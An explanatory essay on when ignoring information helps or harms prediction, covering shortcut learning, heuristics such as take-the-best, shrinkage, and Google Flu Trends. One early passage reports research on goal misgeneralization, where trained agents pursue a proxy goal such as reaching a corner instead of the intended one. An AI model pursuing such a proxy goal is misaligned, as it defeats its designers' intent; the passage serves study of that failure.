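# Selective Ignorance in AI Systems: When Ignoring Information Makes Them Robust and When It Gives Them the Wrong Goal

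## What it means for a system to ignore information

Selective ignorance means leaving available information out of a decision. People do this, and so do statistical models and neural networks, the trainable programs behind most current AI. A doctor who judges chest pain by three symptoms ignores the rest of the chart. A network that sorts animal photographs receives every pixel, but its answer may depend on a small part of the information in them.

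Psychologists and statisticians have shown that a simple rule can predict better than a complex one because it leaves information out. Machine-learning researchers have shown that a network can rely on one convenient regularity in its training data, pass the routine tests, and fail as soon as that regularity no longer holds. Both the rule and the network ignore information. Whether this helps or hurts depends on which information they ignore and how that information behaves where people use the system.

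### Cues, shortcuts and goals

A cue, or feature, is a piece of information that a system can use to predict or to choose. Dark clouds, for example, are a cue to rain. A core feature is a cue whose link to the right answer follows from the intended task and holds in deployment (actual use). For a program that names the animal in a photograph, the animal's shape is a core feature. A spurious cue helps in training, but its link to the right answer weakens, vanishes or reverses in deployment. For example, grass predicts "cow" well because most photographs of cows show pasture, but it doesn't help the program recognize a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail on such pictures.

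A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, so it does well in training and fails when the cue no longer predicts the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately produced one by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). New pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three give the right answer. When the researchers moved the stars and moons around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

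A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it is used in, such as a move from one hospital to another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied that move in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model had learned to recognise the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the model could make a decent guess at the diagnosis from the hospital alone. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

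Systems that act rather than label things can also fail through goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. For example, a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level runs past the coin when it is placed elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and contrasts it with a capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the term to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal.

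Such an agent pursues a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely, using the example of a mouse in a maze. The designers want the mouse to reach the cheese, and in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every best way of getting to the corner is also a best way of getting to the cheese, so reward in such a maze gives no signal against the goal "go to the corner". A maze is distinguishing if at least one best way of getting to the corner does poorly at getting to the cheese. The danger arises when distinguishing mazes are very rare in training but common in deployment.

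Researchers do not agree on what makes a cue spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is non-causal, meaning that two things move together by chance or because a third thing drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal notion of spuriousness in only 4% of them. Much more common were objections that a correlation fails to generalize to new data (44%) or is irrelevant to the task (36%). Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. They describe three complementary approaches, which define it as a feature that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is non-causal, or one that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt.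 In their view, all three approaches describe shortcuts as easy to learn, and a network that learns nothing else cannot solve the underlying task in general.

The causal definition is too strict for judging predictions. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide. The moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so neither causes the other, yet night-time brightness could predict the tides reasonably well. Stability is what counts, and stability is relative to a place of use. Grass is a perfectly good cue to cows for a camera that never leaves the pasture. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, build this into a formal definition: to someone who already knows the core feature, the spurious feature adds information about the answer in training and adds none in deployment. (That covers a cue that goes dead. A cue that reverses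 still carries information, but a system that learned the old direction will misuse it.)

### Where the information drops out

A designer can remove information before the system receives anything. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict how often one search algorithm would beat another on a given optimization problem. Both algorithms check only which of two candidate solutions is better, so the size of the difference cannot affect which algorithm wins. Models that received the sizes used them anyway. Their R², roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, was 0.85 on ordinary test problems but fell to 0.23 when the researchers stretched and squeezed the scale of the values without changing their order. Models that received only ranks scored 0.66 in both cases. The researchers were able to choose the rank-only design because they knew how the algorithms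 worked.

A rule can also ignore information by ending its search early. Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, describe peahens that inspect only three or four peacocks and choose the one with the most eyespots, regardless of its size or how loud its call is. Take-the-best, a rule for choosing between two options, checks cues in order of past accuracy and uses the first one that distinguishes the options to make the choice. It ignores the remaining cues, although they are still available, and which cues it ignores varies from one decision to the next.

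Training can also leave information unused without anyone having chosen that result. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B, receives the X-ray along with the question, yet it replied Yes to all 2,513 questions it answered. It still scored 59.7% on questions about whether a finding was present, because Yes was the right answer about that often. To expose the problem, the researchers kept the question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none of its correct answers, while four other systems changed between 48% and 60% of theirs.

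*MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on visual benchmarks with and without the images. On every benchmark, the accuracy the models reached without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the models use the images, although the result doesn't prove that they ignore an image when they have one.

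When two cues conflict, relying on one means ignoring the other. Standard image networks rely heavily on texture, and Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin that such networks label as an elephant. Saying that the network relies on texture and saying that it ignores shape describe the same decision rule. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) expressed these two descriptions mathematically in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the input changes in a way that does not matter to the task, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that does matter. They could replace the visible content of almost any image in two standard collections without changing the network's output. They also note that the same altered image can count as either kind of error,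 depending on which original it is compared with. Removing a spurious cue therefore does not determine what the network will use instead.

### What it costs to ignore a cue, and what it costs to use one

Leaving out a cue that truly matters sounds like a plain mistake. Often it is one, but not always, and the reason is a piece of textbook statistics. Suppose a model predicts a number, and take the squared difference between prediction and outcome as its error. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out the standard decomposition:

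expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the scatter in the outcome itself, which no model can remove. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over all the training samples one might have drawn. A rule that is too simple to fit the truth has bias. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next, as they do when a rule changes with the chance details of its training sample.

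Brighton and Gigerenzer illustrate the tradeoff between bias and variance with an invented year of daily temperatures that follows a cubic curve. They drew samples of 30 noisy observations and fitted polynomials, curves that become more flexible as their degree rises. Straight lines and parabolas could not take the cubic shape, so they had bias. Curves of degree 3 did best, because those of degree 4 and above also bent to follow the noise, which increased their variance. For London's actual daily temperatures in 2000, with samples of 50 days, a curve of degree 4 predicted best, although more flexible curves fitted the sampled days more closely.

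The same sum determines whether a single cue is worth using. Suppose a cue has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the model's other cues. Its true weight is 0.2, so the outcome rises by 0.2 on average when the cue rises by one unit. The noise variance is 1.

A model that ignores the cue behaves as if the cue's weight were zero. Its predictions are off by 0.2 times the cue, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its average squared error. This is squared bias, and it stays the same however much data the modeller collects. A model that uses the cue has to estimate the weight from n training cases. The estimate is 0.2 on average but has a variance of about 1/n, which adds about 1/n to the model's average squared error.

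With 10 cases, using the cue adds 0.10 to the prediction error and ignoring it adds 0.04, so the model without the cue predicts better even though the true model includes it. With 100 cases, using the cue adds only 0.01, so the model with it predicts better. The two errors are equal at 25 cases. Shmueli's appendix gives the general condition under which leaving out cues improves prediction. For one cue of this kind, it reduces to n < σ²/β², the noise variance divided by the squared weight. Here, that ratio is 1/0.04 = 25.

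The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the cue's weight, so a cue that needs 25 cases at a weight of 0.2 needs 2,500 at a weight of 0.02. Practical models also have many weights to estimate at once. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* cites an estimate that investors who spread money over 50 assets would need about 500 years of stock data before an optimized portfolio beat dividing the money equally.

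*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* objects that discarding information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, because a modeller can instead shrink a doubtful cue's estimated weight partway towards zero. In the example, at n = 10, multiplying the estimate by 0.29 lowers the loss to about 0.03, which is better than ignoring the cue and much better than using it at full strength. But the factor 0.29 comes from knowing the size of the true weight, and a modeller who guesses a factor above 0.57 does worse than one who drops the cue. The objection is therefore right about the ideal procedure, but ignoring the cue can still be safer when there is little data and no good guess about the weight.

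### When the cue changes in use

If the weight changes from 0.2 to -0.2 in deployment, a model that learned 0.2 is off by 0.4 for every unit of the cue. This adds 0.4² = 0.16 to its squared error, plus the 1/n term. Ignoring the cue still adds 0.04, since zero is as far from -0.2 as from 0.2.

| Training cases | Ignoring the cue, either weight | Using it, weight still 0.2 | Using it, weight now -0.2 |
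|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |

If a cue's true weight changes sign after training, more training data only makes the model's estimate of the old weight more precise. Shrinking that estimate halfway to zero helps, but setting it to zero helps more. A milder change, in which the true weight shrinks but keeps its sign, does less harm. A model with unlimited training data still benefits from using the cue as long as the new weight is more than half the old one.

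A cue may be worth ignoring either because the data may be too scarce to estimate its weight or because the weight may not hold in deployment. These reasons are easy to confuse because a simpler model does better in both situations, but collecting more cases of the same kind solves only the first problem. The usual check, testing a model on held-back data, can detect the damage from scarce data but not a cue whose effect reverses in deployment, because the held-back cases come from the same population as the training cases and the cue works there too. *Psychological AI* distinguishes "out-of-sample" prediction, which samples the same population again, from "out-of-population" prediction, which forecasts a future that may differ.

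Neither reason justifies LLaVA-Med-7B's ignoring the X-ray. The X-ray is central to its task, and the systems that did use the image show that it contained something to learn. To judge a system that ignores information, even one that predicts well, we need to know which information it ignores, why, and whether that reason holds where people use the system.

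## Simple rules against regression in twenty prediction studies

Take-the-best, the rule that decides on the first cue to separate two options, is a good place to start because anyone can see exactly which information it ignores. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed it as a model of how people make judgements with limited time and knowledge. Their main test case was guessing which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know the populations may still know whether each city is a state capital or has a football team in the top league. Take-the-best gets from such facts to an answer by three rules:

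1. Search: go through the cues one at a time, the most accurate first.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Decision: choose the city that this cue favours.

If the cities match on every cue, the rule guesses. Cue validity, the accuracy that sets the search order, comes from pairs of cities whose sizes the learner already knows:

validity = correct inferences / (correct inferences + wrong inferences)

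A pair counts only if its two cities differ on the cue, because otherwise the cue gives no basis for choosing between them. Here is an invented example with five known cities.

| City, largest first | State capital | Football team | Intercity station | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | no | yes | yes |
| D | no | yes | no | yes |
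| E | no | no | yes | no |
| Validity | 4/4 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The football cue separates six of the ten pairs. It gets one of the six wrong, because D has a team and the larger C does not, so its validity is 5/6.

Neither of two new cities, F and G, is a capital. F has a football team but no intercity station or university, while G has a station and a university but no team. Take-the-best finds no difference on the capital cue, moves on to football, picks F and stops without checking the station or the university.

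Tallying would pick G, because it counts the cues in favour of each city and chooses the city with more, here two against one. It uses every cue but ignores how accurate each one is, so it only has to learn each cue's direction, meaning whether a "yes" points to the larger or the smaller city. Multiple linear regression, the standard statistical method, estimates a weight for each cue from the training data, allowing for overlap between the cues, and adds up the weighted cues.

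### The contest

Researchers in the 1970s had already found that equal weights could predict almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. When the psychologist Robyn Dawes presented such results at conferences, distinguished listeners called them impossible. The early comparisons did have a flaw. According to *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), researchers fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, but did not do the same with tallying, the equal-weights method.

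Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which of two houses sold for more and which of two mammals slept longer. The data sets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 18 cues. The researchers turned numerical cues into yes-or-no cues by splitting them at the median, so a house had either a large living area or a small one.

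The researchers scored each method by cross-validation. They split each data set randomly in half, fitted the method to one half, and counted how many pairs in the other half it judged correctly. They repeated this 1,000 times per data set. Because both halves came from the same collection of schools or houses, this procedure tests how well a method predicts when data are scarce, but not how well it predicts when a cue changes in use.

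*Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the averages over all 20 data sets. Minimalist, the fourth method, works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

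Regression fit the known data best but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best and tallying lost four each. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists had predicted that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 points below regression, and none predicted that it would win.

The lead is only three percentage points, though, and it depends on using yes-or-no cues. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) reports scores for the same methods with the original numbers left in. Regression and take-the-best both got 76% right. Reducing the numbers to yes-or-no cues, such as "large" or "small" for a living area, had lowered regression's score by eight points and take-the-best's by five. So in the same 20 data sets, ignoring information helped in one case and hurt in another, and the harmful case had the larger effect.

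Naive Bayes, another method on the list, combines all the cues by their validities, as if each were independent evidence. It got 73% right, beating take-the-best on yes-or-no cues without skipping any. Both methods ignore the overlap between cues, which regression tries to estimate, so ignoring that overlap may be the useful part.

The figure of 2.4 cues describes the rule in use, after someone has worked out the cue order. For 83 German cities and nine cues, computing all the validities takes 30,627 checks (3,403 pairs times nine). Critics have called this hidden effort. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that people can adopt a cue order from others, or learn a good enough one from very few cases.

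### Neural networks and other rivals

Regression can only add up weighted cues, so it might have been easy to outperform. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best with more flexible methods on the German cities. It described each pair of cities by nine numbers, one per cue. Each number was 1 if only the first city had the feature, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both or neither did. Taking each pair in both orders gave 6,806 comparisons.

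One competing method was a small neural network with two hidden units. Another, nearest neighbour, finds the most similar pair in its training data and predicts the same answer. The generalized context model uses all the training pairs and gives more weight to the similar ones. C4.5 builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the cues. The researchers gave the context model a small advantage by choosing its one adjustable setting based on its test performance.

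With training samples of up to about 40% of the comparisons, take-the-best matched or beat all the other methods. With larger samples, the other methods were slightly more accurate. Chater and colleagues concluded that the methods performed too similarly on this task to distinguish between them, and that accuracy alone gave no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of human thinking.

The complex methods' advantage at large training samples may come from how they were scored. The researchers tested every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including those it had trained on. With a training share of 90%, a method had already seen at least 90% of the test questions with their answers, which favours methods that memorise well. Brighton reran the contest in 2006 and tested only on unseen cases. Take-the-best then came out ahead at every sample size, and an analysis of the 20 data sets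 gave similar results. The curves that Gigerenzer and Brighton print from this work include nearest neighbour and C4.5, but their network is a perceptron without hidden units, essentially logistic regression, not the network Chater's team had used. In a later comparison on four of the data sets, Brighton and Gigerenzer were slightly more cautious, saying that take-the-best won at most sample sizes, if not all.

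The most informative comparison was with a "greedy" version of take-the-best, which ranks each cue by its accuracy on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Although this ranking accounts for overlap between cues, it lowered take-the-best's accuracy on the German cities to the level of the complex methods.

In the example of the five invented cities, the capital cue settles every pair that includes A, which leaves six pairs. Football settles four of those, so only B–D and C–E remain. The station cue separates just one of them and gets it right, so it receives a perfect score from a single comparison. The university cue gets one right and one wrong. Ordinary validity for the same two cues is calculated from four and six comparisons. The greedy version uses a more relevant measure, how well a cue does on the pairs that earlier cues leave unsettled, but it has so few comparisons left that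 its cue order changes a good deal from one training sample to the next. This is the error from variance described in the last section, and Gigerenzer and Brighton found that variance accounted for almost all of the difference between the two versions.

### When ignoring weights or cues works

In 1975, Einhorn and Hogarth identified three conditions under which tallying does well: the cues together predict the outcome only moderately or poorly (an R² of 0.5 or less), there are ten or fewer objects per cue, and the cues correlate with one another. All three make regression weights hard to estimate. Correlation does so because it is hard to separate the contributions of cues that usually agree, but it also makes the exact weight given to each cue matter less. In the 20 data sets, the average absolute correlation between cues ranged from 0.12 to 0.63.

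Take-the-best can skip the later cues without loss if each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Suppose a linear model gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours a city, the other three can contribute at most 7 against it, so the linear model and take-the-best always agree. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the later cues can together outweigh the first, and the two methods sometimes disagree.

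A related condition uses validities expressed as odds, so 0.95 becomes 19 to 1, 0.80 becomes 4 to 1, and 0.70 becomes about 2.3 to 1. No method can beat take-the-best if the cues are independent of one another given the right answer and the odds of each cue exceed the product of the odds of all later cues. These three cues qualify, since 19 is more than 4 × 2.3 and 4 is more than 2.3.

Both conditions assume that the learner already has the right cue order. Gigerenzer and Brighton show why this matters with two artificial environments in which take-the-best has no bias. In one, the cues were uncorrelated and each outweighed the later ones combined, yet the greedy version predicted better. In the other, every cue correlated as strongly as possible with the outcome, and ordinary take-the-best predicted better. Which rule predicts better therefore depends partly on how reliably each learns its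 cue order from the sample, even when the later cues can't change the answer.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also trained the methods on very small samples of two to ten objects from 19 of the data sets. Tallying did best with two objects. With three or more, take-the-best with the original numerical cues did best. Trained on seven objects, it got 74% right, two percentage points less than when trained on half of each data set. Regression on the same numerical cues overtook tallying only at nine objects.

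Take-the-best's accuracy depended far more on getting the cue directions right than on getting the cue order right. Across repeated runs, the correlation between correct directions and good predictions was 0.6 to 0.7 at the smallest sample size, while the correlation for order never rose above 0.2. With two to eight training objects, it was more likely than not that all three of the most valid cues were out of place. Directions are also easy to learn. Two objects gave the right direction for a cue about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%. Order still helped, because Minimalist, which used the same directions but a random order, did clearly worse.

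### The Bayesian objection

None of this answers the last section's objection that a modeller can shrink a doubtful cue's weight instead of dropping the cue. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love support this objection in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They show that tallying and take-the-best are extreme settings of models that use all the data, and that less extreme settings predict better.

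Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimise

squared errors on the training data + θ × sum of squared weights

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, so the model reacts less to chance patterns in its sample. Bayesian statisticians read the second term as a prior, which is an assumption about which weights are plausible, made before seeing the data. Here the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and θ equals the noise variance divided by the variance of that curve. A narrow curve is a strong prior, so it takes a lot of data to move the weights away from zero.

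To derive tallying, the researchers assume that each cue's direction is known and cut off the half of the prior curve with the wrong sign. As they strengthen the prior, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratio between any two approaches 1. Only ratios matter when choosing between two options, since dividing every weight by a thousand leaves the same option ahead. In the limit, the model counts cues, and the training data no longer affect its choices.

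Take-the-best needs a different construction. The model makes one copy of the outcome for each cue and predicts every copy from all the cues. The prior penalises only the cross-weights, which connect a copy to cues other than its own. Without a penalty, each copy gives the ordinary regression prediction. With an infinite penalty, each copy depends only on its own cue, whose weight is 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. (The football cue above has a validity of 5/6, so its weight would be 2/3.) The model then uses the copy with the strongest output. This copy always belongs to the most valid cue on which the options differ, so the model makes the same choices as take-the-best. If the copies get equal votes instead, the result is tallying again.

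Parpart and colleagues ran both constructions on the 20 data sets, training on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and averaging over 1,000 random splits. In the model with known directions, a prior of medium strength beat both tallying and full regression in every data set at every sample size. Regression also beat tallying here, which reverses the earlier result. They explain that regression could no longer get a cue's direction wrong. This fits what Katsikopoulos's team found about directions and suggests that many of regression's losses in the original contest came from weights with the wrong sign.

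The less-is-more effect returned when the models had to learn the directions themselves. With 10 and 20 training comparisons, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it in 11. The advantage faded with more data. For house prices, take-the-best led after 20 training comparisons and regression led after 100. But a prior of medium strength again scored best, in all 20 data sets according to the main text, though only "usually" for the take-the-best version according to the appendix.

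Chater and colleagues mention simulations from 1999 in which ridge regression had already beaten take-the-best on the German cities when data were scarce. Gigerenzer and Brighton had also cited ridge regression as a method that often succeeds by accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, so the two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest.

In the last section's one-cue example, the best factor for shrinking the estimated weight was 0.29. It comes from a general formula, with β the true weight, σ² the noise variance and n the number of training cases:

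β² / (β² + σ²/n)

For any real but uncertain effect, this lies strictly between 0 and 1, so we would expect a peak somewhere in the middle. Finding the peak beforehand is harder; Parpart's team tried about 20 strengths and used the test results to identify the best one. The peak was in roughly the same place for small and large samples, which should help anyone who has worked on similar problems, but not someone with ten comparisons and a new problem.

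The general argument that more information can only help also holds only if the model describes the situation correctly. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that their take-the-best construction does not meet this condition, because it treats one outcome as several.

### What remains of less-is-more

With few cases and overlapping cues, a rule that ignores most of the information often predicts better than ordinary regression. The critics reproduced this result on the same data but changed the explanation. Simple rules do well because they make strong assumptions that suit many environments, such as the assumption that cues differ little in weight. A method that makes the same assumptions less rigidly can usually do better. Gigerenzer and Brighton had written that, where ignoring information improves prediction, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no extra effort.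 This is true of the complex strategies they tested, but not of a method with a well-chosen prior.

Another approach keeps the one-reason decision but improves how the rule learns. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) treats the cue order and directions as uncertain. Its model combines the answers from every possible order, weighting each order by how well it explains the training data. The model did as well as the classic rule or better on four data sets and beat logistic regression on three. On the fourth, about cars' fuel mileage, logistic regression won at all but the smallest sample size. Adding a feature that ignores small differences in a cue helped considerably on the mileage data but slightly hurt performance on two of the other data sets.

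Some recent work doesn't claim that simple rules are more accurate. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes heuristics as ways to decide faster and more frugally "with little loss in accuracy". This is the older view that heuristics trade some accuracy for less effort, and the Bayesian objection doesn't challenge it.

The objection also concerns predictions, and a good decision may need less information than a good prediction. Berg and Hoffrage (2009) give the example of seat belts in *Compressed Environments*. Lack of sleep, the time of day and the location all help to predict a car accident, so a forecaster should use them. But a driver who thinks a seat belt is worth wearing even on the safest trip will always wear it, and so loses nothing by ignoring these cues, even when there is enough data to estimate their weights accurately.

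## Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

In the last section's contests, each method's test cases came from the same collection as its training cases. Flu forecasters rarely have that advantage, because the virus and the behaviour of the people who catch it change from year to year. From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated the level of flu from what people typed into Google's search engine. Its average error for the United States was almost twice that of a rule that repeats the last official figure.

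The official figure comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Nearly 3,000 healthcare providers report how many of their patients have a fever with a cough or sore throat (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). Each week, the CDC calculates these patients' share of all visits. Collecting the counts takes time, so the figure arrives one to two weeks late. Google wanted an estimate within about a day.

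### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the original method. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and worked out each one's weekly share of all searches in a region. They used no medical knowledge to narrow the list. The selection had three steps:

1. For each term, fit a model that predicts the CDC's figure from that term alone, separately in each of nine regions. This took 450 million models.
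2. Score the term by how closely its predictions follow the official figures in weeks left out of the fitting, averaged over the regions.
3. Add together the shares of the top-scoring terms, and keep the number of terms that predicts best. That number was 45.

The final model used the sum as its only variable:

log-odds of a flu-related visit = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of a flu-related search

The log-odds of a share p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For another 42 weeks from 2007 and 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

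The weakness was in the weeks used to select search terms. There were 128 weeks for each region, spread over four flu seasons, and the CDC provided no figures for the months in between. Any search that rises and falls with the winter therefore scores well. Of the 55 terms ranked just below the cut, 19 had nothing to do with flu. These included searches about high school basketball and "oscar nominations", which ranked 81st. Requiring a match in all nine regions removes terms that fit one region by luck, but it doesn't remove basketball searches, because the season is in winter everywhere. The held-out weeks don't help either, because they come from the same winters.

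The cut at 45 happened to exclude the plainly irrelevant terms. Many of those that remained were still only indirectly about flu.

### The failures of 2009 and 2013

In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC researchers, found that the correlation between Google's estimates and official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured how far flu-related visits rose above their normal level for the time of year. In the first wave, Google's estimates showed only 3% of the rise in the CDC's data.

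Cook and colleagues traced part of the problem to particular searches. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figure, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia", which had tracked it just as closely before, now gave estimates that were too low. People were searching less for the complications of flu, and those searches made up a large part of the model. The researchers add that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer. They also say that mildly ill people were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would raise the official figure.

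In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one trained partly on the first wave. It had about 160 terms, only 11 of them from the old list. Cook and colleagues give the share of search volume that each kind of term contributed:

| Kind of search | Example | Original model | 2009 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu | "pnumonia" (so spelled) | 42% | 6% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
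| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Symptom of flu | "fever" | 8% | 69% |
| Symptom of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Name for flu | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

When the engineers went from 45 to about 160 search terms, they kept the same basic method, which adds the terms into one variable and fits two numbers. This is closer to tallying than to multiple regression, except that popular searches count for more. The complexity was in searching through millions of candidate terms, and this search now produced terms that were more directly about flu. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from a book by Gerd Gigerenzer, is therefore only partly right to present the larger number of terms as an attempt to fight complexity with complexity.

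The new model erred in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. For the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated flu-related visits at 10.56%, while the CDC reported 4.52%. In *Google Disease Trends*, the engineers' own account, Copeland, Romano and colleagues blame news coverage that led worried but healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this in 2009. The service's filter for sudden spikes was designed for ones lasting three to seven days, but the extra searches continued all season.

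Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the overestimate. The estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, before the coverage that the engineers blame, and the model had done relatively well during earlier flu scares. Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine altered what people searched for. Under either explanation, the number of flu searches per case of flu had changed, and even search terms directly about flu produced wrong estimates.

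The 2013 revision dampened surges linked to news and switched to ElasticNet. This regression gives each term its own weight and shrinks the weights towards zero, much as ridge regression does. For that worst week in January, the old model's estimate was 10.56%. Retraining it on data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate to 8.21%, and ElasticNet gave 5.82%. The revised service still overestimated the next season's peak by about 30%. Medical Economics reported that Google reconfigured the model in 2014 to include CDC data. Google closed the service in 2015.

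### One number instead of 50 million searches

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. If oₜ is the official figure for week t and pₜ the prediction, then

pₜ = oₜ₋₁

The heuristic has no parameters to fit. It ignores all search data and every past official figure except one. The four researchers, including Gigerenzer, took it from psychological research on how people rely on recent experience when conditions change. Forecasters have long known the same rule as the naive forecast.

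The test covered every week with a Google estimate, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The heuristic missed by 0.20 percentage points on average (its mean absolute error), and Google Flu Trends missed by 0.38. Since flu accounted for about 1.8% of visits on average, both errors are large enough to matter. The heuristic was also closer in most weeks in each of ten regions, and leaving out the period before the 2009 revision hardly changed the result.

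Copeland and colleagues' figures for the winter of 2012–13 show the difference at its most extreme:

| Week starting | Official figure | Last week's figure | Its error | Google's estimate | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December | 4.65% | 6.07% | 1.42 | 8.62% | 3.97 |
| 6 January | 4.33% | 4.65% | 0.32 | 10.11% | 5.78 |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 4.33% | 0.19 | 10.56% | 6.04 |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 4.52% | 0.30 | 9.41% | 5.19 |

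### Was last week's figure available in time?

The comparison is fair only if forecasters could have known last week's figure when Google made its estimate. The CDC's weeks run from Sunday to Saturday, and it publishes each week's figure on the following Friday. A forecaster making one forecast a week could therefore apply the heuristic on Friday, a day before the current week ended and before Google's final estimate for that week came out at the weekend.

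However, Google also updated its estimate every day. On a Wednesday, the newest official figure was for the week before last. Lazer and colleagues tested a simple regression that used figures this old for the 2013–14 season. The revised Google model did slightly better than the regression, but chance could explain the difference.

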